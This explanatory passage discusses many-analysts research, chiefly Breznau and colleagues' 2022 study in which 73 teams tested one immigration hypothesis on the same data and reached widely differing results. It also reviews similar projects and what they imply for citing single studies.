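Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, examined whether researchers who test the same claim on the same data get the same answer. In their study, 161 researchers in 73 teams tested the prominent hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team received immigration figures and the same surveys from 31 mostly rich countries, which asked whether the government should provide things like pensions and health care. Breznau and colleagues promised everyone co-authorship whatever the result, so no team had a reason to look for a striking one. The teams also submitted their plans before they ran their analyses.

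Seventy-one teams produced numerical estimates from 1,253 statistical models. With each team given equal weight, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. If immigration had no effect and the uncertainty in every model were estimated correctly, we would expect about 5 per cent of the estimates to be significant, half in each direction.

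The teams also reached different verdicts. There were 89 in all, because some teams gave separate verdicts for the number of immigrants in a country and for the yearly change in that number. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Part of this disagreement may come from differing definitions, because each team decided for itself what would count as rejection.

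Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of these differences. They coded 166 features of the models and the teams, such as which survey question a team used, how it allowed for differences between countries and what its members believed beforehand. Many features appeared in only one or two teams, so they used the 107 more common ones. These features left 95.2 per cent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Apparently the results depended on combinations of small choices, many of which the researchers would not have thought worth mentioning.

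Neither expertise nor prior belief predicted a team's results, which suggests that confirmation bias was not the main problem. But when George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same data in 2024, they reported that teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for social policies, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones. Both findings could be right if bias shifts the averages of the most committed teams but accounts for little of the total spread.

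Other fields have similar results. An early project asked 29 teams whether football referees were harsher on darker-skinned players, and the answers ranged from a modest negative effect to a strong positive one. Projects with 65 and 164 teams also found wide variation. In 2025 the economist Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues tried to find out why estimates vary so much. They asked 146 teams to estimate three times how an American immigration programme had affected employment. At first the teams worked freely, and the middle half of their estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points. Giving them a common research design didn't narrow the range, partly because teams failed to follow it exactly. Giving them pre-cleaned data reduced it to 2.4 points.

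These projects do not contradict the finding that Forecasting Collaborative teams improved when they used data, because teams can disagree about the size of an effect and still all do better than intuition. But the projects do limit how much a single study can support. An author who cites one regression for each link of a narrative relies at every step on one result from a wide range, and can usually choose which published result to cite.
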